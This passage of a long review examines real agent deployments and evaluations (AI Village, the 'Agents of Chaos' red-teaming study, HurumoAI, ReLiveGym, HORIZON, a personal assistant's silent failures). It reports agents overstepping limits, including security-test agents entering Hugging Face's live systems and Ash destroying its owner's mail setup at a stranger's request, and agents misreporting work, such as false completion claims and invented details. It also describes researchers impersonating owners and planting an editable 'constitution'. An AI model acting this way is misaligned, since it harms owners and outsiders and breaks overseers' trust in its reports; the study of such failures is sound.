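Sol's case also shows why good behaviour in the Village may not carry over to other settings. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks in July 2026 ended up active inside the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts the Village's dataset. OpenAI has named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved, along with an unreleased prototype. The model that politely refused play money in the Village therefore took part in a break-in that summer, though this doesn't establish how much of it Sol did.

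OpenAI's setup and the AI Village had little in common. According to *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, OpenAI ran about 1,200 copies of two models, mostly alone and often on impossible tasks. The copies sometimes ran without cybersecurity safeguards, and their instructions didn't include a way to reach the researchers. The Village runs one copy of each model, always with safeguards and a helpdesk address. Copies of the same two models also behaved differently in OpenAI's runs, where some refused to take part in the hacking, so the Village's single copy of Sol can't represent them all.

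The Village team hasn't seen its agents resort to desperate measures when given impossible goals, such as reducing global poverty. It suggests this is because nobody rewards or selects them for success, and they probably know it. This is plausible but untested, and the way in which a goal is impossible may also matter. An agent that builds a benefits tool can see that as some progress against poverty, whereas an agent with an unsolvable security task makes no progress until it finds a way around the task. The team also acknowledges hindsight, since it searched the Village for episodes that resembled OpenAI's report.

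One of its comparisons complicates the case for teaching agents to leave people alone. Some of OpenAI's agents considered telling a human what was going on but didn't, because they worried that this would count as social engineering, or manipulating people to get around security. They were cautious about contacting humans when humans most needed to hear from them. An agent with Luna's rules might make the same mistake. One possible solution is a helpdesk address like the Village's, which Opus 4.6 used when someone broke into its account.

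## A two-week laboratory deployment and a four-week community of personal agents

AI Digest sets the goals for every agent in the AI Village and can change the rules for all of them at once. Most people who use agents run their own, so each agent works for a different person. Three deployments in 2025 and 2026 came closer to that arrangement. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents in a laboratory, 239 residents of a temporary community in California each brought an agent for four weeks, and a journalist founded a start-up with agents as his colleagues.

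### Six agents and twenty researchers

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging apps, files and scheduled tasks. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage, an email account and a place on one of two servers on the chat platform Discord.

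As in the Village, the agents' memory consisted of text. Each agent kept a long-term memory file and a daily log, and OpenClaw prompted the agent to save important information before compressing the conversation. But these agents could also rewrite their own operating instructions.

Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions, but other people could also write to it. A scheduled "heartbeat" was supposed to wake it every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, but the schedules often failed, and people initiated most of what the agents did. Even after an upgrade fixed some of the faults, the agents didn't use the schedule to pursue goals unless someone explicitly told them to. The two-week deployment probably involved much less independent work than two weeks in the Village.

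The team invited people from the lab and outside collaborators to find weaknesses. It published eleven main cases, ten of them failures, and five more in which the agents resisted an attack. These numbers don't give a failure rate, because the researchers were looking for counterexamples and didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. Ash appears in seven of the ten failures, but this is weak evidence of how Kimi K2.5 compares with Claude, since nobody ran the same tests on all six agents.

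### Tasks without an end

One case began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers decided to test whether they could cause a real loop.

Ash handled the simplest attempt well. When a researcher asked it to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, it watched for about three minutes and stopped. The researcher then asked it to write the time of each check into a file and monitor whether that file went out of date. Ash wrote one script to update the file and another to monitor it, started both in the background and announced "Setup Complete!" Neither script had a stopping condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted that this would waste resources and create processes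 that were hard to kill. But it left its two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

The longest episode started when a researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages, each time with a thought and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days, during which they designed a protocol for coordinating agents and Flux scheduled a task to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. The instructions didn't say when to stop, so the agents were arguably following them. But a person with the same instructions would probably have asked after a day or two whether to continue.

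The conversation used about 60,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 45,000 words. At 5,000 words a day, that is a small amount of computing, even if the count leaves out what the agents had to reread before each reply. Shapira and colleagues say that all the attempts used disproportionate resources, but this doesn't fit Ash's three-minute check. The background scripts are the more serious finding because they could keep running after everyone had forgotten the conversation, and an owner who didn't know about them would have no reason to look for them.

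Doug and Mira also let storage fill up without warning their owner, Andy. A researcher asked each agent separately to remember all its conversations with her, and each kept a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, until Andy confirmed that the mail server had stopped working. The attachments came to a little over 100 megabytes, about half a percent of an agent's disk, so the mail system probably had a much lower limit of its own. The attachments would have reached that limit regardless of what the agents wrote in their memory files. The agents' mistake was accepting an open-ended storage job from a stranger without telling Andy.

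### False reports of completion

Ash did the most damage to the property of its owner, Chris, when a researcher who was not its owner asked it to delete one email. The email contained a made-up password that the researcher wanted Ash to keep secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting the entire mail setup on its machine. It asked the researcher to confirm, carried out the reset and reported that the secret was gone. But the email was still on the provider's server, where Chris saw it. Ash had removed its own access to the mailbox, and Chris had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

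Ash sensibly asked for confirmation before an irreversible step, but it asked the person who wanted the deletion instead of the mailbox's owner. It also destroyed its usual means of checking whether the email was gone. The next day it posted on Moltbook, the social network for agents, that "Nuclear options work". Any agent that learned from that post, including Ash in a later session, would have learned to repeat a method that had failed.

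Ash was also wrong about what it had forgotten. It had published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent, and one of them pressed it to delete what it knew about him. Ash removed the names from its memory files and told him the record was gone. But the conversation was still in its current context, and Ash acknowledged knowing him in a private exchange with someone else. It explained, accurately, that its memory files and current session are separate, but this sounded like an excuse. Village agents usually have the opposite problem of losing information they still need.

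During the same dispute, Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who wrote. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a mute function. If they are right, Ash made a promise its software didn't let it keep, much as the Village agents promised confidentiality in a public experiment.

Agents could also lose track of earlier suspicions when they moved to a new conversation. Ash had identified one person's requests as suspicious and refused to deal with that person again. When the same person posed as Chris in a new private channel, Ash had no access to the earlier exchange and followed orders to delete its persistent files, including its memory and its records of the people it had met. The researchers suggest adding the owner's permanent Discord number to the agent's instructions, which OpenClaw includes in every prompt. This would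 help against impostors on Discord, but an agent would still have to write down its suspicions about a particular stranger to remember them in later conversations.

### Two agents and one source

Doug and Mira each received an email from someone who claimed to be the real Andy and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim. They then asked for confirmation on Discord and took the reply from Andy's account, "I am still me, your creator", as proof. One of them called their matching verdicts "good redundancy".

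The reply gave the agents no evidence about who controlled the account, since an impostor would have written much the same thing. If they had initially seen a 5% chance that someone had taken over the account, Bayes' rule would have left it at 5%, however many of them read the reply. For an independent check, at least one agent needed a source outside the suspect accounts, such as another member of the lab who could speak to Andy in person. Kozobarich similarly argues that the agents reached the right conclusion by a brittle procedure. The Village's belief in the 93 contacts also rested on one source, but that belief was wrong.

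Rejecting the email was still reasonable. The sender offered photographs and answers to personal questions, and Doug objected that accepting them would let the sender define what counted as proof. But an owner who really had lost both accounts would have been rejected too. Andy could have avoided this by agreeing on a recovery method with the agents in advance.

Flux mistook its own earlier messages in a shared channel for those of a second Flux and posted its source code so that it could compare itself with the other agent. Ash worked out what was happening but didn't intervene, and Flux sorted out the confusion after about six minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 made a similar mistake in the Village with its own messages about the Manifold loan. Flux and the Village agent ran on different models and scaffolds, so neither the model nor the scaffold alone is likely to explain the problem.

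### What the agents did well

Doug and Mira also solved a practical problem together. Doug had learned to download research papers, with some human help, and a researcher asked it to teach Mira. Doug's instructions didn't work because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked it with a test for robots. Mira noticed that a supposed paper was only 1.9 kilobytes, looked inside the file and found the test. It told Doug exactly what had failed, and Doug suggested another address, which worked. A check like Mira's would have prevented Ash's false report about the email.

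On another occasion, a researcher asked both agents to move a file. Doug refused and Mira agreed, although they ran on the same model. After Andy reminded them to check their email, the agents posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, and Doug warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to explore their systems. Mira accepted the warning and asked Andy how cautious it should be.

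Shapira and colleagues argue that their agents generally can't tell when a task is beyond them and should be handed to a person. Mira did this here, but only after Doug questioned its judgement. Doug's warning was useful because it was right about what the researcher was doing, whereas GLM-5.2 was wrong in the dispute over the Manifold loan. The laboratory team recognised that agents could also spread false warnings, and tested this after the two weeks. In that test, Ash sent a fabricated accusation against a named person to its entire mailing list.

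In other cases an agent refused to forge the sender of an email, and Jarvis wouldn't edit stored emails directly, although it shared a disk with the mail server. Another time, an agent decoded a hidden instruction meant for other agents and refused to publish it. In these cases the danger was evident from the request itself. The agents did worse when each message looked harmless and the damage built up in a memory file, a background process or a mailbox. The refusals are limited evidence of safety, since several researchers failed to pass as an agent's owner before one succeeded.

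### A community of personal agents

Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, describes a four-week experiment at a temporary community in California in June 2026. It calls the experiment an "agent village" but mentions no connection with AI Digest. Its figures are harder to check than those from the laboratory because it names neither the community nor the organisers.

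The 239 residents first used their agents for everyday tasks, such as checking the community calendar and signing up for events. The agents then joined a matching system. Each looked for people who suited its owner's needs and discussed a possible introduction with the other person's agent. If both agents approved, they suggested a meeting to their owners, who decided whether to meet. One resident walked up to another and explained that an agent called Hermes had recommended that they talk, because the resident needed help with design. Another wanted to share a car to the beach, and after the agents passed the idea around, somebody organised a trip.

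The agents found 9,688 potential connections and proposed 572 meetings, of which both people accepted 147. The article's summary describes these as in-person meetings, but the main text states only that the pairs began talking, so it is unclear how many met. A group of 239 people contains 28,441 possible pairs, so the agents marked about a third of them as promising, unless some pairs appear more than once. They proposed far fewer to their owners. Both people accepted about 26% of the proposals, so if they decided independently, each said yes about half the time.

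That is a respectable result for introductions between strangers, but the residents lived in the same small community, and many of them might have met without help. To measure what the agents added, the organisers could have withheld a random sample of the proposals and counted how many of those pairs got to know each other anyway. About 35 of the requests concerned dating and produced some 670 potential matches, but Huxiu doesn't report how many led to a date.

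The agents used 17.5 billion tokens over the four weeks, or about 73 million each. If the counts are comparable, each agent used over a thousand times as many tokens as Ash and Flux's entire nine-day conversation.

### Disputes on the agents' forum

The residents also built a public forum for their agents. The agents published 469 posts there and drafted and kept revising a charter on the rules they should follow and how they should work together. Huxiu has thin evidence for presenting this as a small society that formed by itself. The posts average fewer than two per agent over four weeks, and a handful of active agents could have written most of them. The article also omits the agents' instructions, so readers can't tell how much an owner's prompt influenced the charter.

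On 13 June an agent called FollowtheFlowers answered another agent's proposal for working together, and one called Agent Plaza 03 then joined the discussion. Both posts came from the same account, according to the records. There may have been an innocent reason, such as a resident trying out two names, but anyone counting support for the proposal by name would have counted that account twice. Agents that draft rules together need to know how many separate participants agree, and they can't learn this from a list of names.

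Five days later an agent called PoolParty suggested making money from the forum. It proposed packaging the discussions with their main ideas and the people involved, then distributing the packages automatically for a share of the revenue. Other agents objected that this would turn the community's conversations into mass-produced content. They argued for several rounds, and the article doesn't report an agreement. An agent that posts about its owner's plans may reveal things the owner never agreed to sell, so neither side could easily claim to speak for everyone affected.

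Some residents also found that their agents had invented details in their personal profiles. Another agent might use such a profile to decide whether two people should meet, and a stranger might accept because of the false details. The residents could at least recognise false statements about themselves, unlike the charities, which couldn't tell that the emails they received about Heifer were wrong. But an owner has to read the profile to find the mistake, and people may use an agent to avoid such chores.

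### HurumoAI

The journalist Evan Ratliff began building the start-up HurumoAI in June 2025 for his podcast *Shell Game*, with help from Maty Bohacek, a student and AI researcher at Stanford. Ratliff's two co-founders and three employees were all AI agents that could email, chat, make phone calls and appear on video. They built Sloth Surf, an app for procrastinators that sends an agent to watch videos for the user and email back a summary. Ratliff says that he wrote none of the code and that thousands of people use the app.

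In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), Ratliff describes how the chief executive, Kyle Law, made up a past for itself. He had told Kyle only that it was a start-up type thinking of co-founding a company. When he asked on the phone for more about its background, Kyle said that it had studied at Stanford and worked at two start-ups. The system added this to "Kyle's memory", a Google document recording everything that had happened to the agent. Kyle consulted the document before every conversation, so it repeated the story whenever someone asked, and each repetition went into the document as well. By early 2026, Ratliff thought the file was about 300 pages long.

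Kyle's invention became a settled memory without being condensed, unlike the unmarked guesses in the Village, because a complete record of what an agent said includes what it made up. To prevent this, the system would have to record where each statement came from, so that "Kyle said this on the phone" didn't later become "Kyle went to Stanford". A longer memory wouldn't solve the problem. The biography did little harm, since Ratliff had asked a fictional character to describe itself.

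The agents' invented work caused more trouble. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff recalls that agents would phone him unprompted with false reports of what they had done that day. The system saved conversations to the agents' memory, so a false report could become part of an agent's past, as Kyle's degree did, although Ratliff doesn't trace a particular case.

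He estimates, from impression rather than a count, that the agents made up about 10% of what they told him. Even a rate that low is a problem for anyone who has to combine several reports. If each report independently had a 90% chance of being true, there would be only a 59% chance that all five reports behind a decision were true (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59).

Ratliff also hired a human intern, Julia, who knew that agents would supervise her. They would give her tasks and then forget them, so they couldn't check whether she had done them well. Julia had to work out which of their requests still mattered, whereas a forgotten task in the Village usually wastes an agent's time.

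Neither interview is a research report, and Ratliff was making a show, which favours the more entertaining failures. He himself warns that without the full prompt, nobody can tell how much of an agent's behaviour is "a stage play". His warning applies to Kyle, whose prompt gave it a character to play, and equally to the Californian agents with their charter.

### Orders, effects and the power to stop an agent

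| | Who gives orders | Who bears the effects | Who can stop the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | AI Digest, and viewers until mid-2025 | strangers, donors, websites | AI Digest |
| Laboratory | the owner, but agents often obeyed others | owners and other researchers | the owner |
| Californian community | each resident | residents whom the agents describe or introduce | residents can refuse a meeting |
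| HurumoAI | Ratliff, and agents in the intern's case | Ratliff, the intern, LinkedIn users | Ratliff, and LinkedIn on its own site |

Owners are likely to notice damage that they suffer themselves. Chris found out about the reset because his agent's mail stopped working. AI Digest lost nothing when the Village's agents sent false claims to charities, so it learned of them only by reading the emails afterwards. But owners notice failures more easily than gradual buildup. Nothing broke while Ash and Flux exchanged messages for nine days, and Doug and Mira's files on the researcher grew unnoticed until somebody measured them. An owner needs a list of running processes and growing files more than another progress report from the agent.

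The power to stop an agent isn't much use without such information. Flux's owner had that power and used it to stop a loop that didn't exist. During the dispute over the published names, Ash spent more than an hour promising to leave the Discord server. Then Chris told Ash that the server belonged to Ash, who could remove anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash immediately agreed to stay. Ash seemed much more obedient than Gemini 2.5 Pro was when AI Digest told it that its bugs were imaginary, but Chris gave an order that Ash could simply follow, while Binksmith was asking Gemini to give up a belief about what it had seen. Ash's obedience also protected Chris only as long as Ash knew who Chris was.

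Even the person who started an agent can't always stop it quickly. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the Clearer Thinking podcast, told Ratliff that he had once clicked a button to reserve a table and accidentally started an AI caller that phoned a Thai restaurant for two days before he managed to turn it off. The restaurant, which had not chosen to use the service, had even less control. LinkedIn had more, because it could close the HurumoAI agents' accounts. It banned most of them quickly, but Kyle gained over 300 connections and gave a remote talk to more than 500 LinkedIn staff before the company banned that account the next day.

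The laboratory's researchers set out to cause trouble, which affected the evidence as well as the risk. They chose requests that were likely to go wrong, so their cases are weaker evidence about an ordinary fortnight than the Village's. But they usually knew the truth and could compare it with what the agent reported. Some of their requests were also ones an ordinary user might make, such as monitoring a file or remembering a conversation, and the agents created endless processes and ever-growing files without anyone having to deceive them.

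The Village's agents mostly corrupted their shared memory by accident, but adversaries can also exploit one deliberately. One researcher persuaded Ash to write a constitution with him and keep a link to the document in its memory file. He could still edit the document, so Ash's rules could change while its memory file stayed the same. Ash later explained the constitution to Jarvis and passed on the link without anyone telling it to. An agent that copies such a link also accepts whatever the document's author adds later, whereas a Village agent that copies a colleague's false note gets only one false belief.

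Divided control makes it harder to say who is responsible. AI Digest chose the Village's goals, tools and contact rules, so people who objected to its agents' emails knew whom to blame. For the deleted mail setup, Shapira and colleagues consider whether responsibility lies with the researcher who asked for the reset, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers of OpenClaw or the company that trained the model, but they leave the question open. The owner and the developers could have prevented the loss most easily, by requiring the owner's approval before an agent deleted anything it couldn't restore.

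The Californian matching system gave the people affected the most say beforehand, since both had to agree to an introduction. With AI Digest's approval tool, staff give the approval instead, and they have to guess what a stranger would welcome. The Village couldn't easily use the Californian method for its emails, because asking a stranger for permission already means contacting them. The method worked in California because the residents had joined a system for receiving proposals, which Rob Pike had never done.

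## What the runs show that benchmarks do not, and how far they can be trusted

Benchmarks that test whether an agent can send email usually use invented recipients, so a real person like Rob Pike would never have appeared in one. They also restore the empty mailbox before the next attempt, and that reset removes most of the conditions behind the Village's failures.

### What a reset leaves out

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, reports that developers usually build and test agents that receive a task, use tools, give an answer and reset. Safety then depends mostly on whether the current instructions and actions are safe. Once an agent keeps its notes and login details between tasks, an old summary can outweigh new evidence, and a false entry can do harm long after the conversation that produced it. By the survey's classification, researchers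 have worked more on storing and retrieving such information than on correcting or removing it.

A test with one button and an empty memory file would have measured how often Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the button, but not how a year of notes about broken buttons affected its next explanation. A separate recall test wouldn't have measured that either, because an agent can fail to use information that its memory supplies. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes a coding agent that worked on one project for eight months. In three consecutive sessions, it proposed building a component that the project already had, although its memory had supplied the design documents in its prompt each time.

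A test that an agent takes alone also leaves out other agents' errors. Claude Opus 4, for example, had no reason to look for 93 contacts until o3 mentioned them.

Benchmarks also don't include outsiders who never agreed to take part, so they can't measure whether a completed action was welcome. A scoring program would have marked the email to Pike as a success because it had the right address, accurate text and a confirmed delivery.

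A scored task also needs someone to decide beforehand what counts as success. For the human-subjects study, a designer might have counted responses and given the agents 39 points for a survey with no experimental conditions to compare. Checking for conditions would have caught the mistake, but agents that knew about the check would have been reminded to include them, and agents in the Village got no such reminder.

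### The case for open-world evaluations

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) defends tests of this messier kind. Tekofsky is a co-author, and the Village is one of the examples. An open-world evaluation typically gives an agent one long, complex task in a real setting. People may help when something irrelevant to the test blocks the agent, and researchers judge the run by reading its logs. None of these features is essential. For example, the paper counts an agent's attempt at a Pokémon game as an open-world evaluation, although the game is a closed environment.

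They argue that benchmark scores can mislead in both directions. A score can be too high because developers can train on any task defined precisely enough to grade automatically, and because test questions leak into training data. It can be too low because a capable agent ran into a robot check or had a small budget. Researchers who run only one or two attempts can clear such obstacles by hand and spend much more on each attempt. This shows them what an agent can do at its best, which gives institutions some warning before the ability becomes cheap and common.

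The group tried this by asking Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. People stepped in five times, but only once because of a failing by the agent, which had lost track of login details it had been given. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form, but a benchmark that scored only publication would still have counted the run as a success.

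A single run can show that an agent is able to publish an app, but an invented phone number in that run is much weaker evidence about the agent's habits. If a behaviour occurs in the only run, the usual 95% confidence interval for how often it happens is 2.5% to 100%. The researchers also suspect they encouraged the invention by telling the agent they would judge it on avoidable requests for help. Most of the Village's best-known episodes concern habits, such as exaggerating or believing colleagues, so the argument for open-world evaluations gives weaker support to conclusions from those episodes than to the conclusion about the app.

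Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. Other researchers can't reproduce a run exactly, and the internet changes between runs. Two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents, so the results can't rank models. People who read millions of words of logs miss things, and human help makes it unclear whether the agent or a person did the work. To limit these problems, the group recommends that researchers say beforehand what they are measuring, rehearse, monitor the agent live, record every intervention, and publish logs and costs.

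AI Digest does well on the last three. Its staff intervene in the open chat, it reports what the Village costs, and researchers can apply for the logs. But it seldom states in advance what a goal is supposed to measure, which makes it easier to find a lesson in whatever happens. Details also get lost quickly. The paper's own table lists the human role in the Village as setup only, although viewers helped for months and staff still send steering messages.

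### Weeks of replayed events

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, runs agents through weeks of simulated time without real-world effects. It replays recorded news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts, showing the agent only what was public at each simulated moment. All the records date from after 1 March 2026, later than the known training data of the models tested, so a model shouldn't already know how events turned out.

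In one of the eight tasks, the agent delivers a daily news digest. In another, it has to raise an alert before news moves the price on a prediction market. The agent is given the scoring rule, the end date and its budget at the start, but it has to decide when to wake up. The researchers compared three ways of doing this, in which the agent set a length of time to sleep, wrote a small program to watch for events and wake it, or managed a schedule of timed jobs.

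The experiments covered eight fairly cheap models, with three to six runs of each setup. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra did best at forecasting and detecting events, and Qwen3.7-plus did best at routine work. No method of waking the agents was best on every task. On the two tasks that required a web browser, agents woken on a schedule did better than agents that chose their own sleep times, which sometimes skipped entire days. But the scheduled agents did worse at managing a set of forecasts, because they woke often and kept pushing their predictions closer to certainty.

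The most striking failure was a run in which Claude Haiku handled the daily digest normally for the first week, slept for three weeks, and tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day. It would have scored perfectly on a one-week test. In the Village, an automatic nudge or a colleague's complaint might have woken it, so the same model could look more reliable there than it is alone.

Other runs went wrong at the start. When the task was to find Reddit posts that were about to become popular, most agents decided early how long to sleep and barely changed it. A Qwen3.7-plus run that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5 out of 100, while runs that woke every six hours scored 38. One early choice shaped the whole run, so path dependence can arise without a months-old memory file.

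Repeated runs of the same setup also differed widely. When Jin and colleagues compared the five strongest models on each task, these differences accounted for more of the variation in scores than the choice of model or the way of waking did. On the Reddit task, GPT-5.6 Luna with self-chosen sleep averaged 43.3 points with a standard deviation of 11.3. If its scores follow a bell curve, two runs of that same setup would differ by about 13 points on average. Its scores for news alerts varied by only about a point, so the amount of variation depends on the task. AI Digest usually has one run per model and no way to tell whether scores on a given task vary a lot or a little between runs.

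The researchers could reduce the damage from bad starts by running three copies and accepting each day's work only from the copy with the best record so far. On the Reddit task, this raised the average score in all six combinations of model and waking method they tried, which would happen by chance about one time in 64. It also raised average costs by 61%. AI Digest couldn't do the same with outreach, because charities would receive the emails from all three copies.

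### How failures grow with the length of a task

Replay tests endurance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of task length. Wang, Bai and colleagues built the HORIZON benchmark to do that in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026). They define a task's length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. Buying headphones might take eight, and it is still an eight-step task if an agent clicks 50 times. They lengthen tasks by inserting steps that no agent can skip or by joining several tasks together.

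One study collected over 3,100 attempts at more than 700 tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The main comparison used GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025. As tasks got longer, success usually held steady or fell slowly, then dropped sharply. On websites, the sharp drop came after tasks were made only slightly longer, while agents coped with longer database and operating-system tasks.

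The paper attributes this partly to small errors that compound. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would finish 82% of ten-step tasks and 36% of 50-step tasks. But at a constant error rate, success would decline gradually, and fastest at the start. Unless each increase in task length adds more steps than the last, a sharp drop later on suggests that early errors make further errors more likely, or that the agent loses track of the task.

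Wang and colleagues sort the failures into seven categories:

| Group | Categories | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Errors while carrying out the task | unnoticed changes in the environment, misread instructions, bad plans, earlier mistakes that build up | 72.5% |
| Limits of the agent's design | lost information, ignored constraints, false assumptions | 27.5% |

These shares are less precise than they look. A failed attempt can belong to several categories, and a language model did most of the sorting. On 40 attempts, two human experts had an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.84 with one human. People therefore found the categories hard to tell apart, and the model may have matched one person's way of sorting. The paper also concludes that planning and memory failures dominate long tasks, but lost information and ignored constraints together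 make up less than 27.5% of all failures.

That low share is weak evidence about the Village. A task of a few dozen steps fits into one or two Village sessions, so HORIZON barely tests what happens to notes that an agent rewrites for months. The researchers also match incidents from *Agents of Chaos* to their categories, which shows that the categories can describe incidents in real deployments, but not that those incidents occur in the same proportions.

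### Failures that went unnoticed for weeks

Some failures become visible only in a system that somebody uses every day. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied his own personal assistant, which had run about 40 scheduled jobs since March 2026 and sent him digests and messages. Over eight weeks, he documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automatic check passed. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

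| Cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The operating system or app behaved unexpectedly | 1 |
| The code relied on a wrong assumption | 4 |
| An error message disappeared or lost its content | 5 |
| The system turned an error into a believable falsehood | 4 |
| Someone skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool was itself blocked | 8 |

Wu calls the fourth kind of failure "fail-plausible". In one case, a malformed character caused a series of errors, and a script saved the error messages in place of the news notes that a language model was supposed to read. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent it to Wu as a normal digest. Wu thinks this kind of failure occurs only in systems with language models, but in one of his four examples an ordinary fallback script produced the false report.

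Another incident began when the agent wrote "task complete" in a file named HEARTBEAT.md. The agent was taking notes, but the surrounding software treated any text in that file as an instruction to reply with a short code and then deleted that code from outgoing messages, so the user received nothing for 13 hours. In the 60-day case, macOS blocked both a backup and the tools Wu used to investigate it. The tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. DeepSeek-V3.2's monitoring script in the Village had the same defect and printed "EXECUTED" whatever happened.

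The system's automatic checks were good at preventing known failures from returning but poor at finding new ones. It had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks, yet a person reading the output noticed about 70% of the failures. That share is partly a result of how Wu chose the incidents, since he excluded faults that a test caught straight away. His review of 15 incidents is more informative. The checks in place beforehand would have fully caught none of them, while the checks he added afterwards would stop at least half of the problem in 13.

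Wu had no independent person to classify the incidents, and Claude helped him build the system, write up the failures and draft the paper. His record also lacks any failure that nobody has noticed yet. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 recorded runs of seven agent systems on security tasks, or about one for every six runs, so the problem isn't limited to Wu's assistant. But short security tasks can't show how long a failure would go unnoticed in daily use.

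### What replay cannot reproduce

ReLiveGym replays a fixed record of events, so the third week's news is the same whether the agent worked or slept. Jin and colleagues chose this design so they could compare runs fairly. It lets them test whether an agent acts in time, but not what happens as a result. Rob Pike's reply to Claude Opus 4.5, for example, could not have been in a record made before the agent wrote to him.

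Researchers could simulate the people instead, but they would have to decide how a simulated Pike reacts. AI Digest expected a milder response than it got, so a simulation built on its expectations would have made the emails look acceptable. Other agents are easier to include because researchers can run them live, though the runs diverge as soon as one agent answers differently. Memory is the easiest to include because it is a text file that anyone with access can copy.

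| | How long memory lasts | Other agents | Outsiders affected | Scored automatically | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | months | many | strangers, donors, customers | rarely | usually one |
| App Store test | ten days | helpers the agent started | Apple's reviewers | no | one, after two rehearsals |
| ReLiveGym | simulated weeks | none | none | yes | three to six per setup |
| HORIZON | one task | none | none | yes | three per set of tasks |
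| Wu's assistant | months | several models in one system | its owner | no | one |

None of these tests combines repeated runs with outsiders who can react. Ethics is one reason, because every extra run would bother more people.

### The Village as evidence

Tekofsky lists most of the Village's limits herself. Each model normally has one instance with one memory, so for every agent, as for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it is unclear whether its habits come from the model or its notes. Her review of 2025 covers 19 models and 16 goals, but the observations are not independent, because the agents carried their notes from goal to goal and read one another's messages. Four Claude models exaggerating in the same fortnight are therefore weaker evidence of a tendency in the models than four that exaggerated without any contact.

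The general-purpose scaffold mostly affects claims about what agents can't do. Agents that struggled with Gmail's buttons might have managed with a direct command for sending email. Binksmith defends the choice with the example of Pokémon, where developers have written special tools to help models read the game. Models play much better with these tools, but it is then hard to tell how much of the problem the programmer solved. The scaffold matters less for claims about honesty, since trouble using a mouse doesn't explain why agents invented testimonials from teachers.

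Interference between agents makes model rankings unreliable. A strong model that spends eight hours looking for o3's contact list gets less done than it would alone, so its low output is weak evidence of its ability. But the interference is also a finding about how models behave in groups, and nobody could have discovered it by testing them one at a time.

Selection by staff is harder to correct. By June 2026 more than 15 agents were each running 20 hours a week, for a total of over 300 agent-hours a week. Binksmith says the team doesn't notice much of what happens and can publish only a fraction of it. A plea from a trapped AI becomes a story, but a week of competent filing or a boring failure probably doesn't. We therefore can't infer from the published episodes how agents spend a typical hour.

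Researchers with access to the dataset could estimate how often agents invent sources by reading a random sample of agent-hours. If they read 300 agent-hours and found no invented sources, they could be about 95% confident that it happens in fewer than 1% of hours. They would have to check the agents' actions directly, because the model-written summaries are too unreliable for this.

The fundraising totals and Pike's reply are the most reliable evidence, because the totals come from donation platforms and Pike published the reply himself. Counts that staff made from the logs, such as the 300 emails, are a little less reliable because nobody else has repeated them. Explanations of why an agent did something are less reliable still, and an agent's account of its own success needs a second source.

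### One agent alone, and games without a shared chat

AI Digest has run a few experiments in which a single agent pursued a Village goal. According to Tekofsky, these agents were typically about as effective as the whole Village. She does not say which models and goals the team used or how it judged effectiveness.

If the result holds up, the extra agents added little, perhaps because they duplicated work and distracted one another. The 2025 fundraiser fits this explanation, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the public outreach while the other agents got stuck. The agents may instead have lacked something else, such as an audience, in which case adding more of them wouldn't bring in more donors. Several solo and group runs of the same goal, with the same access to viewers, could distinguish between these explanations.

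In the gaming contest, being in a group did help. Agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games. Tekofsky judged that the agents who switched finished with higher totals than they would have reached alone. In the reruns without a shared chat, agents stuck with their first game.

The agents copied each other here much as they did with the imaginary list of 93 contacts, but a newcomer to a game can quickly find out whether the advice is any good, which no one could do with the list. The copying still spoiled the contest as a measure of individual skill, because an agent's total partly reflected a colleague's discovery.

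### What changed with newer models

Progress is clearest where old and new models pursued the same goal side by side. In the chess tournament of December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet played eight. When the agents built a museum of the year, Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits and Sonnet made eight. Both models had the same tools and schedule, so these comparisons are fairer than the one between the two fundraisers, where the newer team raised less than the older team had a year earlier.

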